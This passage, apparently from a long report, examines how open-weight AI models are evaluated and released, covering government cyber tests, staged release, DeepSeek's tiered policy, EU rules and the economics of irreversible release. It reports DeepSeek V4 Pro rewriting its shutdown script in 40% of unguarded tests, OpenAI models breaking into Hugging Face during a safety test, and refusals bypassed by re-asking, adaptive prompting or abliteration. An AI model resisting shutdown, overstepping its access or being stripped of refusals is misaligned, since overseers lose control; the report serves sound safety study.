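Developers now train models to reason before they answer, which has mostly closed that gap, but others may still open. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a warning from the British AI Security Institute that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model. The institute had found that giving a model more computing power while it works can greatly improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own.

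### Government and commercial tests after release

Outside organisations also test open-weight models after release. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers R1 and two later models. CAISI has since evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and several other models.

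The table gives the dates for six open-weight models. CAISI tested the first four, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI tested the last.

| Model | Release | Results published | Delay | Finding on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months | Well behind leading American models |
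| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 5 weeks | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a week | Solved 32% of hard capture-the-flag challenges; GPT-5.5 solved 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 1 month | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted on 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Before the weights were due | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
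| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | 12 August 2026 | Late November 2026 | 15 weeks | Can help find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target alone |

UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3. They write in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. TechInformed reports in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that Moonshot published the weights afterwards.

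The simulated network was the same 32-step exercise that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A test with a single attempt would have had about a 90% chance of missing this capability. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 exercises based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so in 20 on average. By the rule of three, its success rate on similar exercises could still be about 7%.

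Repeated attempts can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that one long run on this network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro sometimes refused shorter exercises, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The British institute also estimated that in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later put the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of that range. If a closed model shows an unexpected skill, open-weight developers may therefore have only about half a year to add a test for it before their own models have it too.

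A developer's published scores on a few familiar tests can also make a model look too strong, even when the scores are accurate. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a well-known science test, but V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some with unpublished questions.

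Two tests of cyber capability can rank the same models differently. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reports that gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag challenges, and Kimi solved 40.0%. On CVE-Bench, Kimi scored 50.5% and gpt-oss scored 42.2%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was more dangerous.

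### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the shutdown script

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro on 12 August 2026, according to China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026). It then paid for an outside assessment, which appeared about 15 weeks later. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of human control. In 40% of relevant cases tested without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down, compared with 12% with guardrails. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails, so the higher figure matters more for an open-weight release.

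A model that can write programs can easily edit a script, so this result is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of its skills. Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, and that it often recognised the shutdown test as a test. This makes the 40% figure hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might play the role that the test seems to invite.

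When attackers trying to get round the model's refusals adapted their prompts to its answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, with the biggest improvement in biology. The model beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia AI thought it might help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

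Concordia AI worked only through an API, although the weights were public, so it could not measure what fine-tuning would add. CAISI ran the earlier V4 Pro itself on cloud-based chips, but used the developer's recommended settings and a standard scaffold. The British institute writes that its tests probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tailor its methods to them. These evaluations independently check the developer's account of a new model, but they leave much of what users could do with it untested.

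These tests also usually happen soon after release. AISLE was unusual in trying a new method on a model that was eight months old. A government institute that tested a model only once, in its first month, could not tell from that score whether later methods had made the same weights more dangerous.

### Finds without a total

A developer can estimate how many capabilities remain unfound by comparing the discoveries of two independent teams, but not from a list of late discoveries alone. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If one team found 20 unexpected capabilities in Tern and another independently found 15, with 10 in common, the second team found half of what the first team found. This suggests that it found about half of all there were, so the total would be about 30. The teams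 found 25 between them, which would leave about five.

The calculation works only if the teams search independently and every skill is equally easy to find. The people who tested models on the FreeBSD flaw were not independent, since they were all following the same announcement. Some skills are also much easier to find than others. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so their findings overlap more and the estimate of how many skills remain unfound is too low.

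The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as gpt-oss had in its own first month. If nobody reports an unexpected skill in Kimi K2 Thinking, that could be because few people have tried it. Interest in any model also fades as newer ones appear, so some skills in the old weights may go undiscovered.

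Successful searches are more likely to become public than failed ones. A company that sells a scanner has a reason to publish a 17-year-old flaw that a cheap model can spot, but little reason to publish a hundred tasks the model failed. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often a new method reveals a hidden skill. Criminals and intelligence agencies, however, have a reason to hide their successes, because a skill that helps them find flaws is more valuable while nobody else knows about it.

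Failures can mislead too. If clearbluejar had stopped after one run of each model, he would have reported that neither could find the flaw. Researchers could build a more useful record by running every new scaffold or prompting method several times on each of a fixed set of old open-weight models and publishing all the scores. The scores would show how often and by how much later methods improve on the original results for known tasks, but they would not cover skills that nobody has thought to test.

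## Staged release and release rules in practice

Since surprises can come months after launch, a developer may prefer a staged release, in which it widens access step by step, looks for problems at each step, and publishes the weights last, if at all. Staged release predates today's open-weight models, and some companies and governments now have rules about when weights may be published.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

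OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The company feared that people would use the largest version to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk, so it published the four versions from smallest to largest over almost nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version published |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
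| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI searched for signs of misuse, including on online forums, and shared the largest version with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions on a scale of 10. The average was 6.07 for the second-smallest version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the one before it. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

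By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model. The lack of reported misuse was weak evidence of safety, since a competent propagandist would not discuss the work on a public forum. Withholding the model had also become less useful, because two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own version of it in August. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train.

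The stages gave outsiders time to study the model, but nothing they learned stopped the next release. Each release was irreversible, though it put only a slightly stronger model in public hands. Staged release works if danger grows smoothly with model size. If Tern's developer published a small version first and watched how people used it for three months, it would learn little about a skill that appears only in the full model, such as completing all ten steps of the attack on a pump controller.

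### What each stage can reveal

Developers can instead stage access to a single model. The usual steps are outside testers, a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and finally the weights.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Dangerous skills in fields that the developer's own staff know poorly | Anything the testers lack the time or access to look for |
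| Monitored API | Unexpected uses, new prompts and scaffolds, ways round refusals | What the model can do after someone changes its weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Which skills rise with further training, and how much data that takes | The effect of methods the service does not support |
| Weights | What many independent users find with any method | Discoveries that users keep to themselves |

A monitored API is a good way to find skills that nobody thought to test, such as Tern's skill with pump controllers, because the developer can see what customers ask for. OpenAI tried to get some of this information early by simulating deployments with old ChatGPT conversations, but live users bring new requests that suit the new model.

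However, the API stage shows the developer only part of what a model can do. In the notation used earlier for elicitation, the developer sees S(m) only for methods m that work through the API. Abliteration, activation steering and private fine-tuning require the weights, so a longer API stage would not reveal their effects. The unlearned model that Che and colleagues attacked could have been hosted for years with almost no sign of the knowledge that tampering brought back.

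Hosted fine-tuning closes part of this gap, because customers train their own copies on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers choose the data, the training procedure and the measure of error to minimize. A provider could rerun its dangerous-capability tests on these copies to see whether ordinary customers' training had raised any scores. If a water company trained Tern on its maintenance records and the copy became much better at attacking controllers, the developer would learn this while it could still withdraw the copy.

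Casper and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service has a different purpose when it is a step towards open weights. Providers normally block harmful training data, so attackers disguise it. A developer that plans to publish the weights would usually leave the data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse, and attackers would have little reason to disguise anything. This seems too optimistic about attackers who know the weights are coming, because they can avoid being watched by waiting a few weeks and training the model on their own computers. Hosted fine-tuning should therefore reveal more about dangerous capabilities that arise by accident from legitimate work than about deliberate misuse.

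Developers can also share only part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so the user can change some of the weights but cannot run the model alone. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, and that little is known about how the difficulty depends on the number of hidden layers or the size of the model. Sending data back and forth for every fragment of text also slows the model down. Alternatively, developers can tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users do not have them. They can also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

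### Eleven days for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the clearest recent case of a developer offering hosted access before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI opened the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the last day of the period it had announced. The joint British and American assessment, published four days before the weights, found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from trying to write exploits. There is no public evidence that this finding or anything else from those 11 days changed the release.

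A stage this short can catch common problems but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose Tern's hosted version gains 20,000 new users a week, and one user in 100,000 would try it on an industrial controller. In 11 days about 31,000 people would use it, and there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them would try it on a controller. Over nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release, the chance would be more than 99.9%. Even then, someone at the company would have to notice the conversation and understand it.

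In Thinking Machines' account, Inkling went from early access for four outside organisations to the release of its weights, without a public hosted stage of this kind. OpenAI's gpt-oss took a similar route in 2025. In July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests, and OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. It has not reported any changes to the model as a result of those tests.

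### Thinking Machines' conditions for wider access

In July 2026 Thinking Machines proposed a more demanding version of staged release, in which the developer chooses "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The evidence has to cover both the model and society's defences, so a model too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once people have fixed the software flaws it can exploit.

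The company gives each stage a task:

- Defenders get early API access so that they can find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The winning team in a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
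- Vetted safety researchers get access to the model's internals, which lets them study how its safeguards fail and how capable it becomes after training.
- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the company can still respond.

Under the Thinking Machines proposal, the developer doesn't have to end a staged release by publishing the weights. The developer needs a reason to move to the next stage, which is an important difference from GPT-2 and Kimi K3, whose developers moved on unless something went badly wrong.

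Thinking Machines' proposal does not yet specify what evidence should justify each step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt progress or how to measure whether defences are ready. Two developers could therefore follow the same rule with the same test results and reach opposite decisions. Thinking Machines plans to publish a more detailed framework.

Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, since a tool built around one model may be out of date within months. But moving fast leaves less time for rare capabilities to turn up and for slow repairs to be made. A web browser can be patched overnight, while a waterworks may run the same pump controllers for decades. A sensible length for the hosted stage therefore depends on which capability the developer is worried about, which the developer can't know in advance if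 the capability is unplanned.

The company did not put Inkling through all these stages. It says that Inkling was not among the most capable models and that stronger open models were already available. It expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier. The first real test of the proposal will come when Thinking Machines wants to release a model and no stronger open model exists.

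### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that hosted access and open weights now need separate approvals, so approval to launch a model on the company's website does not cover releasing its weights for download. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

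DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek evaluates what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assigns a separate tier for each risk rather than an overall ranking.

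| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

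A red line here is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the L2 conditions, which require the company to prefer protections that still work after release, test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release. For each danger, DeepSeek also records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its causes, the risk the model adds to what already exists, and the cumulative risk. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

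Separate tiers prevent a modest average from concealing one dangerous skill. Suppose Tern's developer adopted the policy and got these invented scores:

| Area | Tern | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 40 | 58 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

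Tern is weaker than the best open model on average, but it would still need the committee's approval because of its score for cyberattacks. (DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so a real assessment would be less tidy.)

A weakness of this policy is that underestimating a model's capabilities both makes it look safer and reduces the scrutiny it gets. If the evaluators had used a poor scaffold and Tern had scored 50 for cyberattacks, it would have fallen into L1 and avoided the extra analysis. That 12-point difference is small compared with the gains that better prompts and scaffolds have produced on the same weights. Tern would also move from L2 to L1, with no change to its weights, if another company published an open model that scored 65.

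DeepSeek's own V4 Pro shows how the lowest tier, L1, might work in practice. Concordia AI compared the August version with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and judged its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested. That would place it in L1 in every area. But Concordia AI stressed that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use, since the model broke safety rules much more often when it ran without guardrails.

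#### Guardrails, refusals and fine-tuning

For every model it wants to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is better than testing only the hosted version, but the tested model still has the refusals it learned in training, which a downloader can remove.

Press accounts of the policy mention no requirement for adversarial fine-tuning or a helpful-only version. Tests without guardrails therefore fall between an ordinary API evaluation and the gpt-oss study. They would show that V4 Pro rewrites a shutdown script more often when nothing filters its output, but not what it could do after a month of training on exploits. DeepSeek could include such training in its analysis of the red lines, and a safety margin for an L3 model would be hard to defend without it. Outsiders may never know whether it did, because the company has not committed to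 publishing the full analysis.

Risks outside the four areas have no tier. In 程's account, the evaluations, thresholds and risk estimates are all organised around those areas. Tern's skill with industrial controllers would belong under cyberattacks, but the tests would detect it only if they included controllers. An unexpected skill at financial fraud might not fit any of the four areas. After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and accept reports of problems from outsiders. This could reveal such a skill, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

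The people who apply these rules mostly work for the company. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which should reduce the pressure to assign a low tier. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek published the policy only this month, so it has no record of compliance yet.

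### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Even if they publish the weights, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

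The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably fell below that threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 7.6 billion seconds, and an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use. Even at full speed throughout, which no training run achieves, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but the presumption alone would not have required OpenAI's worst-case study.

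Few people who modify a released model take on a developer's legal duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on those duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The s1 experiment, which greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics, took seven chip-hours. Almost all the changes that could make a safe model dangerous fall far below the threshold, so the original developer has to foresee them.

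Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are nearly the same as DeepSeek's four. Signatories must also carry out a structured search for other systemic risks the model could pose. The search may still miss industrial controllers, but it makes someone responsible for looking beyond the standard list.

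The code is also more specific about elicitation than DeepSeek's published policy. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art methods, such as better scaffolds, more computing power per answer, and fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating a model and to guard against sandbagging. Their effort must at least match what realistic attackers could achieve in the scenario under study. Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an evaluation that used only prompts would be hard to justify. This standard is close to the "bounding adversary" from the Redwood Research essay and has the same weakness, which is that evaluators cannot use methods that have not been developed yet.

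The safety margin is supposed to cover that weakness. A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and leave a margin that takes account of three kinds of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment may have underestimated it
- people may get round or disable the safeguards

All three are more serious for published weights. The code does not specify the size of the margin. A developer could choose 10 points or 33 for a given test and claim to have followed the text, and the evidence on later gains is too uneven to show which is right. The code mentions staged access, including holding back the weights at first, as a possible safeguard.

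### The American order of June 2026

The United States has chosen a voluntary system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a framework under which companies can submit models for review before release. The agencies must also develop a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyberattacks and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Separately, CAISI, the government's testing centre, has agreements with the major American laboratories to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

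Government testers can know about attacks and weaknesses that a company does not, so a classified test might find skills that public tests miss. If the tests included flaws in real industrial controllers, they could detect Tern's skill. But because the tests are classified, a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which exercise it had passed. The developer would then struggle to remove the skill or check whether the result was a false alarm. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from using positive controls to measure the tests' sensitivity. While review remains voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can also decline to take part.

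Both the order's classified tests and CAISI's agreements concentrate on dangers that governments already recognise, where extra testing helps least in finding unplanned capabilities.

### Audits with access to the weights

AISI considers training-data filtering and full-access audits among the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Auditors with full access have the model's weights, so they can fine-tune it, remove its refusals and examine its internals, just as downloaders will. AISI reasons that tests of inputs and outputs cannot assess the risks of a modified model.

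Casper and colleagues make a similar case and add other changes that can weaken a model's safeguards. Users can merge two models, remove parts of one (pruning), store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper chips (quantization), or train a smaller model to imitate it. Most studies ignore these changes and test defences only against fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who report only ordinary tests have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve the scores but that users can remove on the day of release.

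When they wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported doing this too, and the Apertus team tested copies of its model that don't refuse requests. The table compares what outsiders could work with in five recent cases.

| Model | Outside testers | What they worked with | Did they test a modified model? |
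|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, before release | Drafts and training details; SecureBio ran its own tests | SecureBio tested OpenAI's fine-tuned version |
| Inkling | Four organisations, before release | Early access to the model | Thinking Machines reports only its own fine-tuning |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two Swiss government bodies and a security company, before release | Copies from the developers | Yes, with refusals removed |
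| Kimi K3 | The British and American institutes, before the weights came out | The hosted model | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Concordia AI, report published after release | An API, with and without guardrails | No |

Apertus's release came closest to following the recommendation, although the model was probably the least dangerous of the five. None of the published accounts describes outside testers doing their own adversarial fine-tuning before the weights were released.

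Full access would not make an audit complete. Casper and colleagues note that even one standard fine-tuning attack depends on many choices. If auditors try five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), four training datasets, four training lengths and three algorithms, they need 240 runs to test every combination for a single skill. Nobody yet knows which of these runs are redundant. Researchers also report resistance to tampering in different units, including steps, tokens and cost, so audits are hard to compare.

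A partial audit of the weights would give the developer information that it can't get from any hosted stage. The risk of theft is a weaker objection to the audit than it would be for a closed model, because the developer plans to publish the weights soon. A thief would normally get them only a few weeks early. If the audit led the developer to cancel the release, though, the thief would have permanent access to weights that were never published. The developer can reduce the risk of theft by having the auditors work on its own secure computers.

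### Testers short of time

In practice, many outside testers get less access than this and very little time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that some testers had only days with a new model, where they once had weeks. Several testing groups often share one capped API connection, so they run out of requests before finishing a large evaluation.

A shorter testing period makes a clean result weaker evidence. If Tern's testers can make 20 independent attempts a day at a controller exercise, they can make 300 in 15 working days. If all 300 fail, the true success rate is probably no higher than about 1%. Two days allow only 40 attempts, and if all of those fail, the rate could still be as high as about 7%. The developer could describe both results as "no successful attacks in external testing".

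Good exercises are also becoming expensive. The best models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators need harder ones. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for exercises based on serious flaws that nobody had made public. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a single flaw of this kind can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 40 exercises would cost $2 million to $4 million, about what OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend on computing, and they would cover only one domain.

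Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. As an example, Axios cites an incident from the week before its article, in which OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. Earlier access would also help outsiders test open-weight models. Testers who had worked with saved copies of Tern for three months would not have to start from nothing when the final version arrived a week before release.

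Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to testers' need to stay on good terms with companies, which let them in voluntarily. A contract can protect the findings, as Concordia AI's did by fixing its fee in advance and giving DeepSeek no veto, but the company still decides whether to commission a test and when. Once the weights are public, testers can work without permission or a deadline, but their results can then only inform the next release.

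## What an irreversible release requires of the evidence

Longer tests, extra stages and outside audits all delay a release. A developer has reason to accept the delay only if publishing weights is irreversible and the extra time is likely to reveal something useful.

### What happened when weights got out

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers it approved case by case. The following month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also pass it on, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that as more models spread, "you're rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature".

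People did discover a dangerous capability in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway made this image generator with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion and similar tools, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. The links had made it easier for some of these tools to produce such images.

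LAION withdrew the index immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 suspect links removed, but this did not change models already trained on the old index. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway took an older version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation". Other people already had copies and uploaded them again. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one of these copies as a mirror of the withdrawn original, and it was still available in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an archive that someone made because Runway had taken the first page down.

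Users have also removed gpt-oss's refusals by abliteration, producing hundreds of modified copies, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that, across all models, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated versions in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. One free tool can abliterate a model from two lines of instructions, sometimes within minutes.

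Of these three cases, only Stable Diffusion involves a documented harm that the developers did not intend. The other two show how quickly weights spread and how little control the developer has over them afterward.

### The value of waiting

Economists studying nature conservation worked out the logic of irreversible decisions. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, showed that waiting has a value of its own when you cannot undo a choice and expect to learn more about its consequences. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses its title term for the value of the information gained by delaying.

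The usual example is a forest that a government could clear for farming. In the OECD's version, the government waits for one period and finds out whether the forest is valuable, perhaps because its plants contain useful genes. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't, while clearing it is worth 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, a government that commits to keeping the forest forever gets 190 on average, and one that waits and then picks the better option gets 230.

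Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, puts the argument in a short formula. Let B₀ be the benefit of clearing a piece of forest today, p the probability that clearing will turn out to be a mistake, Bₓ the later net benefit in that case, which is negative, and r the discount rate. If the government could restore the forest at will, it should clear it whenever B₀ is positive. If it can't, it should clear it today only if

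- B₀ + p × Bₓ / (1 + r) > 0

Today's benefit must also be large enough to offset the expected regret. This holds even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse, because the formula uses only average outcomes.

Economists have disagreed about how widely the result holds when people can choose any amount of development. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend it and consider the exceptions unusual. They also explain that the 1974 papers had already established it for all-or-nothing choices, which is the kind of choice a developer faces when deciding whether to publish a set of weights.

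Suppose that publishing Tern's weights now would bring society 10 units of benefit, and publishing them after six more months of study would bring 8. Releasing a model with a dangerous capability would do 300 units of harm. The study would detect such a capability 80% of the time, and the developer would then keep the weights private, which has a value of 0. If Tern has a 5% chance of being dangerous, we would expect five of every 100 models like it to be dangerous.

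- Publishing all 100 now brings 1,000 units of benefit and 1,500 of harm, an average of −5 per model.
- Waiting exposes four of the five. Publishing the other 96 brings 768 units of benefit and 300 of harm from the one that slipped through, an average of about 4.7.

With a 0.5% chance of danger, publishing now is worth 8.5 on average and waiting about 7.7, so the developer should publish. The delay costs 2 units in both cases, but at 0.5% it prevents too little harm to pay for itself. In general, if p is the chance of danger and d the chance that waiting reveals it, waiting is better than publishing now when

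- p × d × (300 − 8) > 10 − 8

Publishing at once and waiting are equally good when the chance of danger, p, is about 0.86%. These numbers are illustrative, and people who disagree about open weights often disagree about the inputs. Someone who puts the loss from a dangerous capability at 3,000 units should wait even if p is 0.5%. If the loss from delay were 5 units instead of 2, the developer should publish at once unless p was above 2.1%.

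Waiting can also lead to more openness. At a 5% chance of danger, a developer who had to choose today between publishing and never publishing would not publish, because publishing has an expected value of −5 and never publishing has a value of 0. If the same developer could wait, it would publish 96 models out of 100. The OECD's measure of quasi-option value compares waiting with the better of the two immediate choices. That choice is worth 0 here, so the quasi-option value is the full 4.7.

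The argument also limits how long the developer should wait. Suppose each month of study costs 1 unit and reveals half of the dangers still hidden. If the chance of a hidden danger starts at 5%, the first month prevents about 7.3 units of expected harm, the second 3.7 and the third 1.8. The fourth would prevent only 0.9, less than it costs, so the developer should stop after the third. If the study would reveal nothing, even one month is a waste. The OECD also states that delay gains nothing when the ignorance will remain.

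Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that irreversibility is a vague idea, because time runs one way and so every loss is in a sense irreversible. This includes losses caused by waiting to release a model. If a hospital's computers go down in March because its security staff had no good model to check them with, publishing one in June does not undo the damage. But waiting still differs from publishing, because a developer who waits can choose between the two again later.

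A more serious difficulty is that some of the information comes only from publishing. Tern's developer can't observe what thousands of independent users would do with the weights without releasing them, whereas the forest's owner can study the trees without cutting them down. The 80% in the example is therefore generous if the developer offers only hosted access during the wait.

### Small steps that add up

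The figure of 300 should include only harm that would not have happened anyway. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) credits Kapoor and colleagues (2024) with the argument that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with its substitutes. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, took the same approach in a 2024 report and advised the government to monitor open weights for now rather than restrict them.

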